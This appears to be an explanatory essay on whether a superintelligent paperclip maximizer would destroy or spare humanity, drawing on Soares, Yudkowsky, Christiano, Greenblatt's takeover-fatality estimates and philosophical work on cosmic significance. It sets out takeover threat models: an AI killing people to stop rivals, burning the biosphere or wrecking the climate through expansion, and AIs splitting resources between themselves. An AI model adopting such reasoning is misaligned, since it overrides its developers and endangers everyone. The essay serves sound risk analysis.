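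Other civilizations might also get in the way. According to Armstrong and Sandberg, if civilizations had set out 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light, they could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies. We see no sign of any. If this is because intelligent life is extremely rare, a superintelligence from Earth might have billions of galaxies to itself. But the lack of visitors is also some evidence that traveling between galaxies is harder than the calculations suggest. A third possibility is that a civilization is already here but dormant. Sandberg and colleagues say that such a civilization would leave machines behind to protect its resources, and that these might stop newcomers from launching self-copying probes.

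If two expanding civilizations met, Sandberg and colleagues expect them to be about equally powerful, since both would have reached the limits of technology. They might fight, agree on a border, or join together if their goals were compatible. The paperclip maximizer would then get only part of the universe, though that part might still be very large.

### Small purposes with enormous effects

The physics is the same whether or not the goal is worth pursuing. Dismantling Mercury would take just as long whether the collectors were meant to power paperclip factories or hospitals. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that probes traveling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of planets and other solid matter. If a maximizer turned just 1% of that into one-gram paperclips, it would have about 2.7 × 10⁴⁸ of them. That is enough for more than 10³¹ of Häggström's mountain-sized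 heaps, each containing 10¹⁷ paperclips.

The scale of a system's effects depends on what it can do and how much extra resources would help it achieve its goal. If a superintelligence rearranged a million galaxies, we could infer that it was powerful and that its goal gave it some use for them, but not that the goal was a grand one. It would also remain an open question whether such large effects made its work significant. A system that wanted only to rid the world of malaria would have a far better purpose than the paperclip maximizer, and it might never need to leave Earth.

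## Whether it would destroy the Earth or spare it

A superintelligence that could reach billions of galaxies would lose very little by leaving one planet alone. Gans made a similar point when he said there is plenty to use elsewhere in the universe, and it is probably the most natural reason to think such a system would have better things to do than kill us.

But the system's first power stations and factories would be on Earth, and so would the people who might switch it off. Even if it had little to gain from our planet, it would still have something to gain. People might die because the system wanted them dead, because it wanted to stop them from building a rival, or because it was using the things that kept them alive. The size of the universe is most reassuring in the last case.

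### Death as a side effect

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Nate Soares argues that a system truly indifferent to us could both mine asteroids and burn the forests, as long as the forests contain more energy than it takes to collect them. He is answering the objection that living things contain hardly any energy compared with the rest of the universe, so the system would mine asteroids instead.

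Soares recalls, from a calculation he did years ago, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square meter in a day. If that is right for the whole planet, all life on Earth contains less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. A system with a swarm of collectors around the Sun would gain almost nothing by burning it. Before the swarm was built, though, the extra fuel might speed up the system's work a little, and Soares points out that setting out sooner would let it reach more galaxies.

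Paul Christiano, replying to Soares in the comments, finds it more plausible that rapid industrialization would kill people by wrecking the climate. The world uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power today. If machines doubled that every year, after 13 years they would release about as much heat as the Earth receives from the Sun. The planet would have to become more than 50°C hotter to radiate that heat away, even without extra greenhouse gases. The system could avoid this by moving its industry into space sooner, but if it were indifferent to us, it would do so only when that was better for its machines.

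The swarm itself would also threaten life on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, inside Earth's orbit, and most of them would go up in the last few years of the project. Daylight on Earth would fade over those years, and Soares expects the biosphere to freeze. Waste heat from the collectors might prevent that, but it would reach us as infrared, which plants can't grow on.

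### What it would take to leave us the sunlight

Yudkowsky works out how much energy a system would give up by leaving a hole in the swarm for Earth. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,370 kilometers and is at a distance *D* of about 150 million kilometers from the Sun. To find the share of sunlight that hits it, we divide the area of Earth's disc by the area of a sphere at that distance:

πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

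Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave us our sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will say yes. Offering to trade, which Yudkowsky likens to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77, probably wouldn't help either, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that our work is worth more to the system than our sunlight.

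The $77 figure is right for the light that reaches Earth, but a hole that small at Mercury's distance wouldn't be much use to us. The calculation treats the Sun as a point, but the Sun is over 100 times as wide as the Earth. Through such a hole we would see only a speck of the Sun and get about one thirty-thousandth of our normal daylight. For everyone on the day side to see the whole Sun, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometers across.

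The hole would also have to move with Earth. Any orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so collectors would keep passing between Earth and the Sun. They could turn edge-on whenever they did, letting the sunlight through. A cruder design would have them turn edge-on every time they crossed the plane, wherever Earth was, leaving a transparent band all the way around the Sun.

| Gap at Mercury's distance | Share of the sphere | Same share of $170 billion |
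|---|---|---|
| Follows Earth, Sun treated as a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Fixed band, Sun treated as a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| Follows Earth, whole Sun visible | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.4 million |
| Fixed band, whole Sun visible | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

Nearly all the light that came through a hole of the right size would miss the Earth. If the system put more collectors farther out to catch that light, the loss would fall to only slightly more than Yudkowsky's figure. His figure is therefore about right for a system that adds these collectors, but too low by a factor of about 30,000 for one that only cuts the hole.

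Some readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault gives to things he cares about. At $77 each, he could pay for only about 2 billion things before he ran out of money, and there are far more than that to buy. His wealth is therefore very weak evidence of whether he would pay for any particular one.

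Another reader pointed out that we would be asking to keep something we already have, which is harder to refuse than a request for a gift. That is a fair complaint about the comparison, since most people, presumably including Arnault, think taking $77 from a stranger is worse than not giving a stranger $77. But an indifferent system would ignore that distinction and compare what it could do with and without the sunlight.

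Yudkowsky seems to be right that the size of the solar system wouldn't save us if a superintelligence were indifferent to us. He isn't trying to show here that it would be indifferent. He adds that if we could make a system care about us, it wouldn't need a large solar system to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output, equivalent to roughly a thirtieth of a cent of Arnault's fortune. Growing our food would take a good deal more energy.

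### Whether slight concern would be enough

A system that cared about us only slightly might still spare us if doing so took very few resources. Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would happily spend more than that on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist.

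In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would mainly delay the system, because it might have to hold back its industry while it moved everyone into shelters. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Going by Ord's figure for the yearly loss of galaxies, the system would lose about one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach by waiting a month. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be less than $3.

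Shelters would save people but not necessarily the oceans or forests. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth itself would take more resources, though probably still less than a billionth of the system's total. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth.

The concern could come from the system's training, or other agents could give it a reason to keep people alive. If the system expected to meet aliens who valued human life, for example, it might keep us alive to bargain with them. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, a speculative idea in which agents that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. He guesses an 85% chance that a system that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together these give about a 70%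 chance that small motives would exist and protect people from the system's industry.

A reader of his notes put the chance that a superintelligence would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. This reader argued that trading with aliens would help us only if the aliens minded losing humans in particular and wouldn't be just as pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other kind. Soares thinks it is plausible that an AI would store records of our brains and sell them to aliens, but he says most people would still call that death.

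The same reader's example shows how a system could care about us and still let us die. The reader described an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points from every star it uses, and assumed it would slow down to save us. Killing everyone would lose it 8 billion points, which it could regain by using 8 million stars. By Ord's figures, waiting a month would put more than 10 billion stars out of its reach, so its scoring would justify a delay of less than half an hour.

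Greenblatt's argument therefore works only if the system's concern for us grows with its wealth, so that it would give up a billionth of whatever it had. People's concerns vary in this respect. A churchgoer who gives away a tenth of her income gives more when she gets rich. But a man who refuses a neighbor's offer of $500 to cut down his old oak tree might well accept $5 million, as would plenty of decent people. A superintelligence could care about us in either way, and we can't tell which from its intelligence.

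Greenblatt mentions other reasons a system that cared slightly about people might still fail to save them. An impatient system might care far more about this month than about distant galaxies, so even a short delay would matter to it. Such a system would also have less to gain from taking over and might be more willing to make a deal with people. Or a system might never get around to saving us, just as people and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities.

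Keeping us alive could also become more expensive. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay $1 to keep you alive. That might be enough while air and food are readily available, but once machines are taking the Earth apart, someone has to manufacture both and build a habitat to hold them.

### Whether it would keep us as we are

Some kinds of concern for humans would themselves be dangerous. Soares compares an AI that cares a little about humans to people who want to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that meant altering the animals a great deal. An AI that treated us the same way could end up preserving a facsimile of humanity. Over thousands of years, people who were fond of dogs have similarly altered them through breeding, producing breeds such as the pug.

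*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a similar point about AIs that seem friendly. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way. Yudkowsky and Soares think most slightly human-like preferences wouldn't give us even a slightly nice future. A curious AI, for instance, might want to keep only a sample of people to study.

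But caring about someone can also mean leaving them alone. One of Soares's readers suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. It wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid harming or interfering with those who did. Similarly, a gardener who finds a bird's nest where she meant to put a shed may build the shed somewhere else, without wanting more birds or better ones. This kind of concern would protect us from being "improved" as well as from being killed.

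Current models give this idea a little support. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks much more consistently than it favored any topic or type of work. A reluctance to do harm is closer to the gardener's attitude than to the dog breeder's. We don't know whether this reluctance would survive in a system powerful enough to take over the world. A system that took over against its developers' wishes would already have overridden at least some of the boundaries they tried to teach it.

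### Killing on purpose

A slight concern for people would protect them much less if killing them helped the system to win, for example by stopping them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares doubts that the system could prevent a rival just by monitoring people, since they would try to get around it.

Christiano thinks this danger would be trivial for a very powerful AI. He says it could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. Another commenter says the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and the guards wouldn't use much energy compared with the people they guarded.

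This is convincing for a system that already has its own chip factories and robots, but less so for one still hiding in somebody else's data center. That system would have little defense against people, who have armies and can cut its power. So a weaker AI would have more reason to kill people than a stronger one, and the first AI to try might not be very strong. Greenblatt adds that several failed attempts could kill many people before one succeeded. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing.

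People would probably fight back, too. Greenblatt's shelters would take few resources if everyone went into them quietly, but if machines were visibly heating the oceans, governments would try to destroy the machines. A system that had intended to save everyone would then be fighting them, and sparing them might endanger its whole plan instead of delaying it by a month. Very slight concern for people wouldn't justify that risk. The system could try to disarm everyone first without killing them, which would be easier the further ahead of us it was.

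Rivalry between AIs could also make a short delay lead to a large loss. Suppose two AIs have the same number of factories, and each doubles its number every month. If one stops for a month to build shelters, the other will have twice as many factories by the end of the month, and the first AI's share will have fallen from a half to a third. An AI without rivals would lose one part in 60 billion from the same delay. Christiano thinks that conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could agree to stop racing, but as one commenter notes, they could also agree to divide everything between them and leave us out.

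An AI might also want people dead for its own reasons. Humans feature heavily in its training, so it could end up with strange preferences about us. Greenblatt considers this unlikely because he thinks an AI that reflected on such preferences would probably come to want something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive.

### How likely people would be to survive

Greenblatt's estimates all assume that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. Given that, he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points and a wish to kill or alter people for about 4, with the takeover itself making up most of the rest. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The overall share of people who die is then

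0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half. He counts it as death if an AI changes people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, so the figures include some of the unpleasant ways of being cared for.

He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, but he later lowered this to perhaps 20%. Christiano gives a roughly 50% chance that billions of people would die if there were a takeover.

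Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, and they expect it to do this by consuming the Earth for resources. They don't claim to be certain, and compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save him. Their prediction is about what happens if we rush into building AI smarter than humans, so it includes the chance of a takeover, whereas Greenblatt and Christiano assume one has happened. Someone who thought a misaligned takeover was 20% likely could accept Greenblatt's figures and still put the overall chance of extinction from such a takeover at only 5%.

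The dispute is mainly about whether a superintelligence would have any reason to spare us, since nobody involved thinks that doing so would use a large share of its resources. Greenblatt puts the chance that it would have a small motive to spare us at 85%, and the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity at 25%. If we used his reader's estimate of 10–15% for the motive instead, the chance of industrial expansion killing that many people would be nearer 90% than 25%.

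## Whether large effects make its actions significant

We can't tell from the size of a change whether it was good or bad, or whether it deserves anyone's attention. A superintelligence that filled a billion galaxies with paperclips would have changed more of the universe than all of humanity ever has. Someone who thinks paperclips are beneath such a mind might reconsider because of that scale, but the project could still be trivial.

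### Moving planets around

The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, imagines a device that lets us change the orbits of planets in distant galaxies. Nothing lives on these planets or ever could, and how they move makes nothing better or worse. With the device, we could have an enormous effect on the universe, but Kahane doubts that this would comfort anyone who felt insignificant. If rolling one rock up a hill is pointless for Sisyphus, rolling billions of them across space is just as pointless.

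Kahane proposes that a thing's importance depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value in some domain, compared with other things there. Intrinsic value is the value something has in itself, rather than as a means to something else. More important things merit more attention and concern. A slip of the tongue can be important to someone's career without being important to her country. Cosmic significance is importance in the largest domain, which includes everything that ever exists anywhere.

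Something's significance can therefore change while its value stays the same. Suppose the lives on some planet are worth 100 units in total. If nothing else has any value, that planet accounts for all the value in the universe. If it is one of a million such planets, it accounts for a millionth, although its inhabitants are no worse off. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, concludes that the vastness of space doesn't reduce our significance, because most of it is empty. Other civilizations would reduce it, but we don't know whether there are any.

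Bad things can be significant too, and Kahane's examples of important people include Hitler. So a paperclip maximizer could be significant without doing anything worthwhile. If Earth has the only life in the universe, killing it would destroy everything of value that exists. Filling a billion galaxies with paperclips afterwards would add nothing to the loss if those galaxies would have stayed lifeless anyway, so the system's most significant act would be killing life on Earth, perhaps in its first year.

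The philosophers David Benatar and Nick Hughes object that nothing can be cosmically significant without having cosmic effects. Kahane answers that a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. A month of agony at the end of a pleasant life makes the life as a whole much worse, even though the agony doesn't affect the earlier years. Similarly, a superintelligence that cured every disease on Earth but never acted beyond it could change the value of the universe more than one that rearranged every lifeless galaxy within reach.

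Benatar also points out that having the most value isn't the same as having much. The bowhead whale may live longer than any other animal in the universe, but two centuries is still very short on a cosmic scale. Kahane agrees about value but says significance is always comparative. He accepts that in a universe with no other consciousness, even "a glimmer of snail-like sentience would be precious".

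The comparison has the awkward consequence that an event can become less significant without doing any less harm. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (Lovett and Riedener, 2019) explores a similar view, on which how much it is fitting to care about something depends on its share of the world's total value. If astronomers discovered a million thriving civilizations, the death of everyone on Earth would become a much smaller share of what matters. But it would still be just as bad for the people who died, and their friends could reasonably refuse to grieve less. To judge how much harm a superintelligence has done, we need to know how much value it destroyed, and the cosmic significance of its actions can be a misleading guide to that.

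### Whether lasting longer would help

In his 1971 essay *The Absurd*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that being tiny and short-lived could not make our lives pointless, though people often say it does. If a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one would be infinitely absurd. If our lives are absurd at our present size, they would be no less absurd if we filled the universe. And if it isn't enough for our actions to matter now, it wouldn't help if they still mattered in a million years.

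Nagel gives us a reason to deny that scale can make a worthless project worthwhile, even for a being that really does fill galaxies. If one paperclip is worth nothing, 10⁴⁸ of them are worth nothing, and a trillion years of computing pi is no more meaningful than an afternoon of it. But scale can multiply the value of something that already matters, so he gives us no reason to ignore the scale of a worthwhile or harmful project. If one happy life is good, a billion may well be a billion times better.

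Nagel thought life is absurd for a different reason. We take our lives very seriously, yet we can step back and see that we can't fully justify doing so. A mouse can't step back, so its life isn't absurd. A superintelligence presumably could step back, and making it larger wouldn't remove the problem. But the problem might not trouble a paperclip maximizer, whose goal never depended on a justification.

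### The lives those galaxies could hold

A lifeless galaxy might still matter because of who could live there. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives we lose by not having settled the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. He starts from three figures:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- Advanced technology could use each star to power about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
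- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, and simulating its surroundings wouldn't take much more.

Dividing 10⁴² by 10¹⁷ gives 10²⁵ simulated people for each star, or 10³⁸ in the whole supercluster. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom puts at about 10²⁹ a second. Because some people doubt that a simulation could be conscious, he also estimates the loss for biological humans. With 10¹⁰ of them around an average star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion lives a second.

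Bostrom gets from lost lives to lost value by assuming that these lives would be worth living. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on how many other happy people there are or on when it is lived. These last two assumptions belong to the total view, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The argument can still work if they are weakened somewhat. For example, if variety is part of what matters, the trillionth happy life may add less than the first, but the loss will still be huge as long as some large part of the value keeps adding up.

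Bostrom concludes that someone who holds the total view should care far more about whether we ever settle space than about how soon we do it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization could use them for just one billion, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, so it would be worth waiting that long to reduce the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. Ord's figures for how quickly galaxies become unreachable suggest that the same reduction in risk would be worth an even longer delay, of about 50 million years.

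EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use Bostrom's title for the loss from failing to expand into space, although he meant the loss from delay. The loss from failing to expand matters most for judging a superintelligence. On the total view, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a tiny part of the damage done by a paperclip maximizer. Most of the damage would be the loss of the happy people who could have lived in the galaxies it used for paperclips.

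This makes its expansion significant after all, but only if someone would otherwise have made good use of the galaxies. If people were never going to leave the solar system, the maximizer's expansion takes nothing from them. If they would have filled the galaxies with misery, stopping them might be an improvement. If aliens would have settled the same galaxies, the maximizer's worst effects might be on them. Bostrom limits his estimate to one supercluster partly because a larger region is more likely to contain places that someone else will have colonized first.

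### Counting only people who exist anyway

Many people don't think we owe it to anyone to bring them into existence. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist whatever we do. So the 10³⁸ people who might have lived in the supercluster lose nothing by never existing, because only people who exist can lose something.

In practice, this view excludes nearly everyone not yet conceived. Almost any large change to the world also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. A superintelligence that took over would change who was born in the next century so much that none of those people would count as existing regardless of what it did.

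In 2003 Bostrom considered the case where nobody alive could expect to benefit from settling space. On this view, the loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for each of 6 billion people. He compared this with poverty, hunger and disease, as a terrible loss that didn't outweigh everything else. But if people now alive have even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy the resources of other stars, they have a great deal to gain from advanced technology. They gain this only if the technology arrives before they die, so speed matters as well as safety.

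Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for a choice between launching a superintelligence at once and never launching one. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

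(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would fall to 33%. When Bostrom also allows for waiting while the technology gets safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

The two views differ greatly on how long a delay is worth accepting for safety. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average. If a superintelligence could prevent all 62 million yearly deaths, and we count each death equally, the reduction is worth a delay of about 15 months. On the total view, it is worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

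Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. The life-expectancy calculation leaves out things most people care about. By the same calculation, it would also be right to kill 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept that. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the person-affecting stance isn't the one he would endorse all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible view.

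On the person-affecting view, most of the significance of the paperclip maximizer's actions would lie in what it did on Earth. Killing 8 billion people would be a catastrophe, and it would be much worse if each of them lost 1,400 years of life rather than 40. What the maximizer did with distant galaxies afterwards would matter very little, unless someone already lived there.

### If the universe is infinite

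Both views have a problem if the universe goes on for ever and contains infinitely many people. *Infinities in ethics*, a LessWrong article, uses the example of whales. If the universe contains infinitely many whales, it will contain infinitely many whether or not we save the ones on Earth. Adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change an infinite sum. If there is infinite suffering as well as infinite happiness, the total is undefined.

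On this reasoning, a superintelligence that killed everyone on Earth and took over 4 billion galaxies would make no more difference to the total than someone who stubbed a toe. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, point out that this threatens the case for caring about the far future, because that case depends on how much value the future could hold. Philosophers call the problem infinitarian paralysis, because if every act has only finite effects, ranking outcomes by their totals gives no reason to choose one act over another.

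Several repairs have been proposed, and *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism*, an extended conference abstract, describes Expansionism as the leading one. To apply it, we draw a sphere around some point, compare the value inside it under each option, and let the sphere grow. If the option where people survive is ahead by 8 billion lives in every sphere from the size of the Earth upwards, it is better, even though both totals are infinite.

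The drawback of expansionism is that a universe's value can depend on where everyone is. Imagine infinitely many happy planets and infinitely many miserable ones. If every region has two happy planets for each miserable one, the sum keeps growing as the sphere expands. But we could rearrange the same planets so that every region has two miserable ones for each happy one, and then the sum would keep falling. Expansionism implies that the second universe is far worse, even though the same people live the same lives in both.

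The other repairs have different drawbacks:

| Repair | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperreal numbers | Uses infinite numbers that get bigger when we add one | Someone has to choose how to assign them to infinite worlds, and the choice looks arbitrary |
| Bounded domains | Counts only what happens within some limited region | Suffering just outside the boundary counts for nothing |
| Discounting | Counts later lives for less, so that the sum can stay finite | At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today |
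| Limit-discounting | Shrinks the discount towards zero and checks which option stays ahead | Rearranging the same lives in time can change the ranking |

Discounting would make nearly everything a superintelligence did in other galaxies irrelevant, because its probes would take millions or billions of years to get there. But Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that many of the other repairs let us ignore the parts of the universe we can't affect, provided the part we can affect is finite. Bostrom's argument about the supercluster would then still hold, with little change.

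Cosmic significance is harder to defend. Even if killing everyone on Earth makes the universe worse, as expansionism implies, the people killed would be a vanishing share of an infinite population. Nothing a superintelligence did to a finite number of people, however terrible, could then be significant in Kahane's sense on the largest scale.

Tarsney and Wilkinson add that we can't quite rule out physical scenarios in which our actions have infinite effects, and that these scenarios leave serious problems unsolved. A system that maximized expected value might give up everything else for one chance in 10³⁰ of creating infinitely many happy lives, because even a tiny chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value. LessWrong's article calls this fanaticism. A very powerful system of this kind might dismantle the Earth to test a theory of physics it thought was almost certainly false.

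### Paperclips, emptiness and happy minds

Suppose a superintelligence reaches a lifeless galaxy that nobody else would ever use. It can leave the galaxy alone, fill it with paperclips, or fill it with happy minds.

| How we judge it | Left empty | Paperclips | Happy minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the size of the change | No change | Enormous | Enormous |
| On the total view | No gain | No gain | Enormous gain |
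| On a person-affecting view | No gain | No gain | No gain, unless existing people move there |
| By a simple sum in an infinite universe | Total unaffected | Total unaffected | Total unaffected |
| By the total view with expansionism | No gain | No gain | Enormous gain |

Except for the size of the change, none of these standards makes a galaxy full of paperclips any better than an empty one. Even if the paperclips were beautiful, their beauty might count for little with no one there to see it. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that nothing in a universe without minds could be good in itself. G. E. Moore thought that unseen beauty had some value, but little enough to neglect. Kahane adds that if unseen beauty counted for much, the beauty of all the lifeless canyons in the universe might outweigh everyone's suffering, which is hard to believe.

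A bigger complication is that the machines making the paperclips might be conscious. If they were, the paperclip galaxy could be wonderful or horrible depending on how they felt. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to prefer happy machines to miserable ones unless their mood affected production.

Filling the galaxy with happy minds would also reduce our significance. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars and 10 billion people lived around each, there would be 10²¹ people, and the 8 billion on Earth would be fewer than one in 100 billion of them. A superintelligence could make humanity almost insignificant in this way without harming anybody, and most of us would probably have no cause for complaint.

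### Whether significance would matter to the system

Kahane says that important things merit attention, but he doesn't think everyone has to attend to all of them. For example, he can justifiably ignore events of immense importance in Moldovan history. People also use "important" in a weaker sense, as when they call something important for counting blades of grass. That gives us no reason to care about it unless we already want to count grass.

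For a paperclip maximizer, steel is important in this weaker sense, and human lives are important only when they help or hinder production. If it learned that killing everyone would be the most significant event in the history of the universe, it wouldn't change its plans unless moral truths motivate by themselves or it also had another goal.

Some people want their lives to matter. Kahane argues in *Importance, Fame, And Death* that being important can be a genuine good for a person if it comes from a positive impact and reflects what she herself has done. A system trained on human writing might pick up the same ambition and find errands and paperclips unsatisfying. But without Kahane's conditions, the ambition would be dangerous, because a system that wanted only to make the greatest possible difference to value might find it easier to destroy the only life in the universe than to improve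 it.

A system that cared about value itself would be safer, though its actions would depend on its theory of value. On the total view, it would have strong reason to spread happy minds through the galaxies, and to be extremely careful beforehand, since a mistake could prevent all those minds from existing. It might also want to use the Earth's matter to support more minds than it does now. On a person-affecting view, it might cure malaria and old age and see no reason to leave Earth.
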